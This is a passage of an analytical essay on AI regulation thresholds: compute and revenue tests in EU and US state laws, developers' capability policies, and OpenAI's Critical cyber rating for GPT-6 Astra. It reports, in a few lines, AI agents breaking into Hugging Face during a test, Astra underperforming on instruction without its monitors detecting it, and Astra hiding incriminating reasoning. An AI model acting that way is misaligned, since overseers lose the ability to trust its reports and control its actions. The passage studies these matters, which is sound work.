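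Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when its governor signed SB 315 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law uses the same two thresholds and adds a yearly independent audit for large developers, which neither of the other states requires (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

| Law | Compute threshold | Duties that follow from compute alone | Further duties above $500 million in revenue |
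|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, with exceptions | Notification, risk assessment, testing, incident reports, security | None; revenue plays no part |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Transparency report for each new frontier model; incident reports within 15 days | Safety framework; summaries of risk assessments |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 FLOP | Transparency report for each new frontier model | Safety framework |
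| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP | Transparency report for each new frontier model; incident reports within 72 hours | Safety framework and yearly audit, both from 2028 |

State laws use the compute threshold to identify models, and through them their developers, and the revenue threshold to identify companies. Firms that only use or build on other developers' models have no obligations, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The hospital-software company in the licence would therefore be exempt in New York, though its supplier might not be.

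The revenue threshold also affects enforcement. The main penalties in Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version of the bill passed by the chamber where it began, apply only to large developers. They are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. New York also limits civil enforcement to large developers, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. A smaller developer that skipped its transparency report would be breaking the law without risking one of these fines.

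The fines are small relative to a large developer's revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York cut its maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $10 billion, or $1 million roughly every 13 minutes.

### Estimating training compute

For a typical large language model, a developer can estimate training compute from two numbers:

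C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters (the values a model learns), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it is trained on. For each token, each parameter is used in about two operations when the model processes the token, and in about four more when the training software calculates how to adjust that parameter. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, P is the number used per token.

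Meta reported that its model Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, had 405 billion parameters and that it trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is almost four times the EU threshold but well under half of the states', so the model would be presumed dangerous enough for extra duties under EU law but would not need a transparency report in California.

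A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the time they run, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieve. The Commission's guidelines do this for Nvidia's H100 chip, using a top speed of 989 trillion operations a second and assuming the chip achieves half of it. At that rate, 10^26 FLOP takes 56 million chip-hours, or almost four months on 20,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $112 million.

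Compute thresholds appeal to lawmakers largely because a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, but can test a model's abilities only once the model exists. Large training runs also leave invoices and usage logs that a regulator could inspect without understanding the model. The Commission found it impossible to list every task that a general-purpose model should be able to do. It values compute because it combines the size of the model and the amount of data in one number, but calls it "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

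Training compute is easy to check only with access to the developer's records. Several leading companies now publish neither number in the formula, so outsiders have to guess. The Commission also accepts estimates with a margin of error of 30 per cent. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may therefore have used 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

A model's compute total also depends on which operations count. California's total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The EU's total covers nearly all computation that adds to the model's abilities, including what is used to generate private synthetic data (training text written by another model), even if the developer discards some of that data. It excludes safety tests and experiments that only gave researchers information. Because the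 EU treats all of a provider's later training as part of the same model, a provider cannot stay below the threshold by dividing one long run into stages.

The EU has a separate rule for firms that modify somebody else's model. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that such a firm normally becomes the provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A hospital-software company that adapted Llama 3.1 405B to billing would have to use about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to become the provider, far more than such work needs.

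Even when training compute is counted exactly, a weaker model can exceed a threshold that a stronger one does not reach. One of the Commission's anonymous examples has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, below the 10^23 threshold. Another has only 600 million parameters but 36 trillion tokens, which gives 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, above the threshold. The published details of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini match the first example, and those of Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B match the second. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, their developers reported scores of about 69 per cent for Phi-3-mini and 53 per cent for Qwen3-0.6B.

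### How a fixed number goes out of date

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Epoch AI's researchers estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. That is an improvement of nearly three times a year. If the yearly factor is g, a capability that needs C₀ today will need, after t years,

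C(t) = C₀ / g^t

The table starts from a capability that needs exactly 10^26 FLOP. A factor of six is slightly above the top of Epoch's range.

| Years later | Compute needed if algorithms improve 3 times a year | Compute needed if they improve 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

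At the slower pace, a capability that the state laws only just covered would also fall outside the EU's presumption after about two years and one month, and at the faster pace after 15 months. Epoch measured how well models predict text, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous skill may fall at a different rate.

Developers are also using more compute. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* counts a handful of models above 10^26 FLOP in 2026, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A fixed threshold therefore covers more models over time, while models trained with less compute than the threshold reach the capability it originally marked.

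Which of these problems is bigger depends on the target capability. The EU's target is relative, because a model has high-impact capabilities if it matches the most advanced models of its time. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) acknowledges that this group may change from year to year. With a relative target, a fixed threshold mainly produces false triggers, which can be remedied by raising the threshold, because it comes to cover models that are large by 2024 standards but no longer among the most advanced.

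California's law is aimed at something closer to an absolute level of danger. It concerns catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. A model that can give expert help with a biological weapon is no safer because stronger models exist. Missing a dangerous model is therefore a worse error than covering a harmless one, and raising the threshold would make such misses more common. The legislature partly foresaw this problem and wrote into the act that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that new laws may then be needed.

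Efficiency gains can also let a company train a stronger model with less compute than its previous one. Epoch estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, a weaker model that OpenAI had released about five months earlier. OpenAI had apparently put more of its effort into reinforcement learning on a smaller base model. The estimate is uncertain because OpenAI does not publish its training compute, and Epoch expected the next generation to use more compute again. But if GPT-4.5 was above 10^26 FLOP and GPT-5 was below it, rules like California's would have required a transparency report for GPT-4.5 but not for GPT-5.

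A developer can also improve results without further training by letting a model compute for longer before it answers. For example, GPT-6 Astra's official ARC-AGI-3 score in the Standard harness was more than three times as high at maximum reasoning effort as at low effort. A user with a large budget may therefore get better results from a model than the developer did when it assessed the risks. No statute described here counts this computation toward its threshold.

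Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output, is harder still for a compute threshold. Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP and puts it well above the EU threshold. The teacher then writes 10 trillion tokens of training text for a student with 20 billion parameters. Writing takes about two operations per parameter and token, so the student's total is

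(2 × 4 × 10^11 × 10^13) + (6 × 2 × 10^10 × 10^13) = 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP

The student is just below the threshold because the EU guidelines do not count the compute used to train the teacher. They also exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data that is publicly accessible. Read literally, the guidelines would allow the developer to bring the student's total down to 1.2 × 10^24 by publishing the teacher's text. The Commission could still designate the student under Annex XIII if it were nearly as capable as the teacher. New York's original act explicitly covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing, but the amended definition refers only to the 10^26 threshold.

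### Whom the revenue threshold spares

California's legislature wanted to track the frontier without "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A transparency report takes a few days to write, whereas a safety framework, regular risk summaries and a yearly audit require permanent staff. Revenue indicates fairly well whether a company can pay for compliance, though it is a poor guide to what the company's models can do. The state also already has much of the revenue data from tax returns.

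A capable laboratory with few sales can fall below the revenue threshold. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 to build safe superintelligence and sell nothing before then. Press reports in April 2025 put the company's value at $32 billion. Money from investors is not revenue, so a company like this could train the most capable model in the world and still owe only the lighter duties. Under the first version of New York's bill, a single training run at the $112 million worked out above would have made it a large developer, regardless of its sales.

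Because affiliates' revenue counts, a laboratory that belongs to a large group qualifies even if it sells nothing itself. But a company is an affiliate only if it controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares a controlling owner with it. A big technology company with a minority stake would normally not count, however much it has invested.

The laws use revenue from the previous calendar year, which further delays their effect on fast-growing developers. A developer that grew fourteenfold in a year, as Anthropic did, would reach $1.4 billion from a base of $100 million, but it would still count as small until the following January. In Illinois, it would then have another 90 days before the duty to hire an auditor began. Hundreds of thousands of businesses might be using its models by then.

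High revenue alone does not bring a company under these laws either, because both conditions must hold. A firm with $40 billion in revenue would have no obligations under them if it had never trained a model with more than 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

### Is compute good enough as a first filter?

Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that existing thresholds were likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. She added that governments had not explained why they chose 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. In one of her examples, the 2024 model Llama 3 8B outperformed the much larger Falcon 180B from 2023. By the formula above, training Llama took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a fifth of the roughly 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP used for Falcon.

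Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend a more limited use of compute in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They agree that it is a crude proxy and should not decide which safeguards a model needs. They would use it as a first filter, to pick out models whose capabilities regulators and developers can then test. No other measure combines its advantages for that purpose: it generally rises with capability, developers can calculate it before training, outsiders can verify it, and a threshold based on it exempts anyone who cannot afford a very large training run.

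Hooker's example weakens this position less than it seems to, because the two models come from different years. Within one year, developers who use similar methods do tend to get better models from more compute. Her example does show that the threshold needs regular revision. She proposes thresholds that adjust automatically to the models of the day, combined with other measures of risk. Heim and Koessler also want periodic updates and additional criteria, so the two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest.

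They differ more on how much a missed model matters. Suppose developers release 40 large models in a year, and ten of them have a dangerous skill. A compute filter selects twelve models for testing, eight of them dangerous. Testing clears the other four at modest cost, so the false triggers do little harm. But nobody tests the 28 models that the filter left out, two of which are dangerous, so better tests would not find them. The safety of a filter therefore depends on how well a regulator can bring in dangerous models from below the threshold.

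The EU's power to designate models is such a route, but California and Illinois have a much slower one. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, and from 2029 Illinois's emergency management agency may suggest changes in its own yearly report. In both states, the legislature has to act. On this point, Hooker's criticism applies more strongly to the state laws than to the EU law, even though the state laws impose lighter duties and a lower threshold would therefore do less harm.

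### A compute limit in a contract

A private agreement has also used training compute as a ceiling. Under the October 2025 terms between OpenAI and Microsoft, if Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to build AGI models before OpenAI declared AGI, those models would be "subject to compute thresholds". OpenAI gave no figure and said only that the thresholds were significantly larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time. *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* (Ticong, 2025) interprets this to mean that Microsoft had to stay within the limits.

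Compute suited the two companies well as a proxy because Microsoft could plan a training run within the limit, and an auditor could check its data-centre records without deciding whether the resulting model was close to AGI. A dispute would more likely have been about whether the model used OpenAI's intellectual property, since the published limit did not apply to models that Microsoft built entirely with its own methods.

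The effect of a fixed ceiling would also have changed over time. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after two years Microsoft could have achieved within the limit what would have taken nine times as much compute at signing, which would have weakened OpenAI's protection. But if rivals kept increasing their training compute, Microsoft would have found it harder to keep up. The published wording is also ambiguous, because the "size of systems" could mean the total number of operations or the number of chips in the data centre. A limit on chips would have allowed Microsoft to double the computation by training for twice as long.

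## Specific dangerous capabilities in developers' safety policies

California requires large developers to publish thresholds for dangerous capabilities but lets them choose the thresholds. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote policies with such thresholds before any state required them. The policies set separate thresholds for particular skills, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and attach safety duties to each. A developer can therefore guard against a dangerous skill without deciding whether the model is AGI. For example, a model may be good at breaking into computers even if it edits video badly.

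OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds only for capabilities whose risks meet five criteria. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI can still act on some dangers that do not meet these criteria. For example, if a model could help someone make a nuclear or radiological weapon, OpenAI would strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the US government. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025 because it did not fit the criteria.

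These policies rate each capability separately, so one model can receive several different ratings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, rates Astra "Critical" for cyberattack, "High" for biological and chemical weapons, and below High for AI self-improvement. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model rated High, and a Critical rating also requires them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model.

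### The thresholds in three policies

The table compares OpenAI's framework with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as rewritten in February 2026, and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. A zero-day is a software flaw its maker does not yet know about, and an exploit is a working way to use a flaw.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
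| Cyberattack | High: automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and use of important flaws. Critical: develops zero-day exploits for "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a goal alone | No threshold of its own | Enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
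| Biological and chemical weapons | High: helps "novice" actors make known threats. Critical: helps an expert make a highly dangerous new one, or completes all the engineering itself | One threshold for known types of weapon, another for new types | Enough help to actors with low or medium resources to cause severe additional harm |
| AI research | High: equals a strong mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Critical: fully automates the research | AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress | AI has substantially sped up progress, or can replace any Google team that works on improving AI, at similar cost |

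OpenAI's cyber and weapons thresholds describe what a model can do, and for whom. DeepMind's describe expected harm, which also depends on how many people would attempt an attack. Suppose a model raises a group's chance of a successful attack by half a percentage point, and a success would kill 100,000 people. With 20 such groups, the model adds 10,000 expected deaths, but with two it adds 1,000. The same model could therefore be above DeepMind's threshold in one year and below it in another as the number of groups changes. Expected harm is closer to what the public cares about, but to estimate it a developer has to estimate the number of attackers as well as test the model.

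For weapons, OpenAI measures how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021. If it compared each model with everything available today, including rival chatbots, every new model might seem to add little to the one before, and none would reach the threshold.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of tests and expert opinion. It immediately paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

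Eleven days later, many training and testing jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed for monitoring at roughly 20 per cent of the computing power being monitored. OpenAI had also stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks after a separate incident in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber test. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the delay came from the threshold rather than the break-in.

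OpenAI made the formal designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into exploits, but the score was partly suspect. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then exploited a different one it recalled from its training. OpenAI built a new test set from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

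The stronger evidence came from trials on real software, in which experts supervised Astra for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra broke out of a browser's protections in 29 hours, but that version turned out to lack some of them. It then took another 12 hours to break out of the official release. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

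An outside testing firm, Irregular, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the firm's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems, while its published trials describe one browser and one operating system, so a strict reader could say the designation was made without the threshold being met. The designation is reasonable if test results are treated as a lower bound on what a model can do, as OpenAI treats all of its own, because users may find better ways to prompt and equip the model.

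The consequence was milder than the framework's wording suggests. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses. OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached Critical, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting it on 18 August. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, designated Astra under the existing definitions on 1 September, and launched it on 3 September. In the meantime it had described its new safeguards and judged them sufficient. Whether it kept its promise to halt depends on whether those descriptions count as the missing standard.

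The designation mainly changed who could use Astra's cyber skills. The ordinary version refuses most advanced requests. OpenAI gave fuller access to a small group of testers and planned to extend it to vetted defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. In OpenAI's tests, the ordinary version completed 2.4 per cent of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, compared with 92 per cent with Daybreak Blue access. When OpenAI tried to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, the model refused 91.5 per cent of the time, so another layer of protection had to catch about one attempt in twelve.

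Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may block ordinary customers' legitimate tasks, even some unrelated to security. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit flaws, and released it to selected security customers.

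### The burden of proof

A "cannot rule out" standard reverses the usual burden of proof, much as the EU's compute presumption does. The safety duties begin unless the developer can show that the capability is absent. This matters most when tests are weak. Suppose 10 per cent of new models have a dangerous skill. A good test flags 95 per cent of the dangerous models and 5 per cent of the harmless ones. A weak test flags 70 per cent of the dangerous models and 40 per cent of the harmless ones.

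| | Chance that a model is dangerous if the test clears it | Chance if the test flags it |
|---|---|---|
| Good test | 0.6% | 68% |
| Weak test | 5% | 16% |

If a developer must act unless the chance of danger is below 1 per cent, the good test lets it release the cleared models without further safeguards, but with the weak test it must treat every model as dangerous. If it must act only when the chance is above 50 per cent, it never has to act with the weak test. When a test is poor enough, the burden of proof alone determines whether the developer must act, whatever the test result.

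OpenAI's biology tests are an example of acting on unclear evidence. Many of the questions involve subjects that OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse. Because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts refusals as successes.

| Test for the High threshold | Score that suggests High (%) | Astra's raw score (%) | Score with refusals as successes (%) |
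|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 31 | 55.8 | 63.1 |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54 | 41.4 | 45.4 |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 80 | 63.3 | 90.0 |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4 | 48.4 | 63.5 |

Counting refusals as correct answers changes the result only on the tacit knowledge test, where it is equivalent to adding 16 refusals to 38 correct answers out of 60 questions. A model that refused every question would score 100 per cent, so better safety training can make a model look more dangerous. OpenAI also suspects that two of the four tests have become too easy to be informative. It gave Astra a High rating as a precaution, and accepts that laboratory studies might later show the rating to be wrong.

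Weak tests can also understate a model's capabilities. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to do badly on a test, could do so without its monitors detecting it. There was no sign that Astra had done this without being told to in the capability tests, but the result makes it harder to rule out a dangerous capability from a low score.

### Automated AI research

Testers can check a model's hacking ability by giving it a browser to break into, but they can see AI's effect on AI research only in the progress of a whole company. Developers worry that AI could speed up this research so much that new dangers appear faster than anyone can test for them.

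Anthropic's threshold is met when AI causes a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. In September 2026 the company concluded that this had not happened. The same month, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that its Claude models had "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

The two findings are compatible, because the share of work that AI leads is different from the speed of the whole. If AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speed is multiplied by

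1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

With Claude leading 26 per cent of the work, research would be only 1.35 times as fast even if Claude finished its share instantly, because people would still need the same time for the other 74 per cent. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. Doubling the speed of research would require AI to lead at least half the work.

But the index does not rule out the doubling, because Claude also helps with work that people lead. If the work Claude leads went five times as fast and its help made everything else 1.65 times as fast, overall speed would double. The share of work may also differ from the share of time that the formula requires. For example, Claude may lead many small experiments that nobody would otherwise have run, while a lack of people or chips delays the projects that determine the overall pace.

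Anthropic also has to separate the effect of AI from that of new staff and more computing power, and it can't observe how it would have done without Claude. Its own models made the ratings behind the index. An outsider would need the company's internal records to check either figure.

A model can meet OpenAI's Critical threshold by being a "superhuman research-scientist agent", a phrase that raises all the problems of defining AGI in words. The alternative, which OpenAI calls a lagging indicator, is progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months, such as a new generation of models in four weeks. By Amdahl's law, that pace would require AI to take over at least 80 per cent of the work if the rest did not speed up. At one generation every four weeks, a developer that waited three months to confirm the acceleration would have built about three more generations.

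OpenAI therefore also tests individual research skills. Astra solved 78 per cent of 41 real debugging problems that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days. This was below the company's indicative threshold for High, but even a perfect score would be weak evidence of how much faster the company was progressing.

### Developers can change their own thresholds

Each of the three companies writes its own thresholds, runs most of the tests and pays for the safeguards. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and recommends what to do. Company leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

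In its first safety policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this commitment. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on a published roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on risk.

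Anthropic argued that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold, and that governments had not imposed similar rules on everyone. It also said that one company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. It added that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

The last argument is reasonable, since a pause by one company does little to reduce a danger that its rivals also create. But every developer can make it. If four companies are level, none has a significant lead, so a rule like Anthropic's would not require any of them to pause, even if all four had dangerous models. The promise to pause now applies least in a close race, when companies are under the most pressure to skip precautions.

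A year earlier, OpenAI had changed its policy to take competition into account. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously promised not to release any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The framework itself lets OpenAI relax its safeguards only if this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, if it announces the change, and if it remains more protective than the rival. Even with these conditions, a less careful developer's release can lead a more careful one to weaken its safeguards.

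A developer's interpretation of a threshold can also change when protections are required. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that a watchdog group accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without protections required by its own framework. OpenAI had treated the coding model as High in cyber capability, and the disputed protections guard against a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only if the model could also act independently for long periods. The framework lists them under High cyber capability without that condition, but mentions long-range autonomy in the neighbouring description of the risk. The dispute could lead to a penalty under California's law, though OpenAI could avoid a similar one in future by rewording the requirement.

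Developers have also slowed down when no threshold obliged them to. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026. It also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Anthropic delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). These decisions are evidence that the companies take the risks seriously, but the companies could have decided otherwise without breaking any rule.

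### What outsiders can compel

Chris Painter of METR read a draft of Anthropic's new policy before its release. He told TIME that he understood the change but worried that without clear thresholds, danger could grow gradually with no single moment when people would become alarmed. METR can publish such a warning, but it can't make a developer restore a promise or delay a model.

Outside testers also depend on developers for access. OpenAI commits to independent tests of a model's capabilities only if they are "available and feasible" and it decides that a release warrants them. OpenAI's own report on Astra included Irregular's results, even those that fit the Critical rating poorly. But testers whom a developer has not invited can examine only the version on public sale, with its safeguards on.

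The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. For models with systemic risk, signatories must define levels of risk in four areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must send the European Commission their safety framework and a report on each model, and explain any later changes. They must also use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a suitable evaluator.

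A company that signs the code still chooses its own thresholds and can change them to suit itself, though the code makes such a change harder to hide. Under the AI Act, which binds companies whether or not they sign, the Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a provider to restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of the previous year's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. On OpenAI's forecast revenue of $36 billion for 2026, the maximum fine in 2027 would be about $1.1 billion, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York. The Commission has much less power over a model that a company keeps for internal use, because the act mainly covers models on the EU market.

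### A proposal for one shared measure

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that all leading developers adopt common thresholds. They suggested basing these on perplexity, which they called the company's "closest approximation of model IQ", together with other tests. This would bring back a general measure of ability alongside the separate thresholds for dangerous skills.

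Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower perplexity. Unlike a benchmark, perplexity has no maximum score, and a developer can track it throughout training.

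Perplexity is hard to compare between companies because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a document into 1,000 tokens and has a perplexity of 8. Another splits it into 1,250 shorter tokens and gives the whole document the same probability. The second model's perplexity is about 5.3, although it predicts the text no better. Developers could correct for this by calculating perplexity per character, but they would also have to agree on a text that none of their models had seen in training.

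InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges the problem of comparison. He also accepts that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, so a model could become much better at cyberattacks with no change in its perplexity. OpenAI published its own perplexity results over time, but outsiders cannot verify them because they come from the company's internal code.

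Under the proposal, a developer that reached the first threshold would have to show that it could still monitor its models reliably before it built stronger ones. This would have been harder to show for Astra than for its predecessor, because OpenAI found that Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. Altman and Brockman describe the limits as a choice for society, but they do not say who would set the figure or what would happen to a developer that ignored it.

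## Combining triggers, settling disputes and revising the line

In the hospital licence, the supplier might distrust a trial conducted by the customer's own staff, and the customer might distrust a list of tasks. They could agree to use both tests and specify whether the licence ends when a system passes both or as soon as it passes either one.

### Two tests instead of one

Suppose a contract uses two tests, each with a 10 per cent chance of passing a system that lacks the target capability and a 20 per cent chance of failing one that has it. If the errors are independent and the contract requires a pass on both tests, the chance of a false trigger is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent, but the chance that a capable system fails at least one test is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36 per cent. Accepting a pass on either test makes false triggers more likely and missed capable systems less likely.

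| Rule | False triggers | Missed triggers |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 10% | 20% |
| Both tests | 1% | 36% |
| Either test | 19% | 4% |

Legislators have combined triggers in both ways. The American state laws impose their heavier duties only on developers that exceed both a compute and a revenue threshold, whereas the EU's rules cover a model if it exceeds the compute threshold or the Commission designates it.

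The figures in the table are the best case, because two tests often fail for the same reason. The tasks in both may have leaked into the training data, or one firm may grade both too generously. Suppose a single shared fault causes half of each test's false triggers. Requiring a pass on both tests then gives a false trigger 5.3 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent. If half of each test's missed triggers also share a cause, accepting a pass on either test misses 11 per cent of capable systems instead of 4 per cent. A second list of office tasks would therefore add little to the first, but a trial in the billing office would add more because it has different weaknesses.

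The choice between the rules should depend on what each error costs and how likely the capability is. Let p be the chance that the system has it, f and m the rates of false and missed triggers, and F and M their costs. The expected cost of a test is

(1 − p)fF + pmM

In the licence, a false trigger at the end of the fourth year costs the customer $180 million. A missed one costs the supplier up to $450 million before the next yearly test. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the system has the capability, requiring a pass on both tests costs $18 million on average and accepting a pass on either costs $33 million. At 30 per cent, the figures are $50 million and $29 million. The two rules cost the same at about 18 per cent, and above that accepting either pass is cheaper. Under a safety duty, a missed trigger may harm the public so much that accepting either pass is better even when the system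 is unlikely to have the capability.

The calculation treats the two companies as one, but their interests differ. The customer bears the cost of false triggers, so it will ask for a rule that requires both tests to be met, while the supplier will ask for one that requires only either test. The calculation only shows which rule leaves more for them to share, and they would have to divide it through the price.

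Yearly testing strengthens the case for requiring both passes. If errors are independent and no system ever has the capability, using one test a year gives a ten-year licence a 65 per cent chance of at least one false trigger. Requiring both passes reduces this to about 10 per cent. Yearly testing also gives a second chance to detect a capable system, and the probability that the joint test misses it two years running is 13 per cent.

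### Restraining the party that gains

The supplier gains from an early finding that a system meets the contract's definition, while the customer gains from delay. Events outside the contract can strengthen these interests. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* pointed out that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public while its payments to Microsoft still depended on AGI. When the finding triggers a safety duty, the developer gains from delay.

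Lawyers can restrain a party with such an interest in several ways. One is to have it promise not to withhold consent unreasonably, which works better for approving the test method than for accepting the verdict. A customer that may reject a method only for listed reasons, such as leaked tasks or a tester who owns shares in the supplier, cannot block the test indefinitely.

Audit rights guard against selective reporting. A supplier could run a test twenty times and report only the best result, or not disclose an internal system that would trigger a duty. An auditor with access to the test logs could discover either. Suppliers will resist showing those logs to a customer, so the auditor may be limited to telling the customer whether the records are complete.

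The parties can also remove the profit from delay by using an escrow account held by a third party. If the customer disputes a finding, it keeps its access but pays the extra $30 million a year that the models are worth to it into the account, and the winner of the dispute gets the money. However, an honest customer has to find the cash while it contests a false trigger.

A duty of effort is harder to write because it concerns how a company runs its projects. The most instructive recent dispute over such a duty involves surgical robotics.

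### Johnson & Johnson's surgical robots

When a buyer and seller cannot agree what a company is worth, they often use an earn-out, in which the buyer pays part of the price later if the business reaches set results. In February 2019 Johnson & Johnson (J&J) agreed to buy Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, for $3.4 billion in cash and up to $2.35 billion more tied to ten milestones. Auris's two robots were iPlatform, for the operating room, and Monarch, which guides a thin scope into the lungs.

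| Milestone | Payment | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
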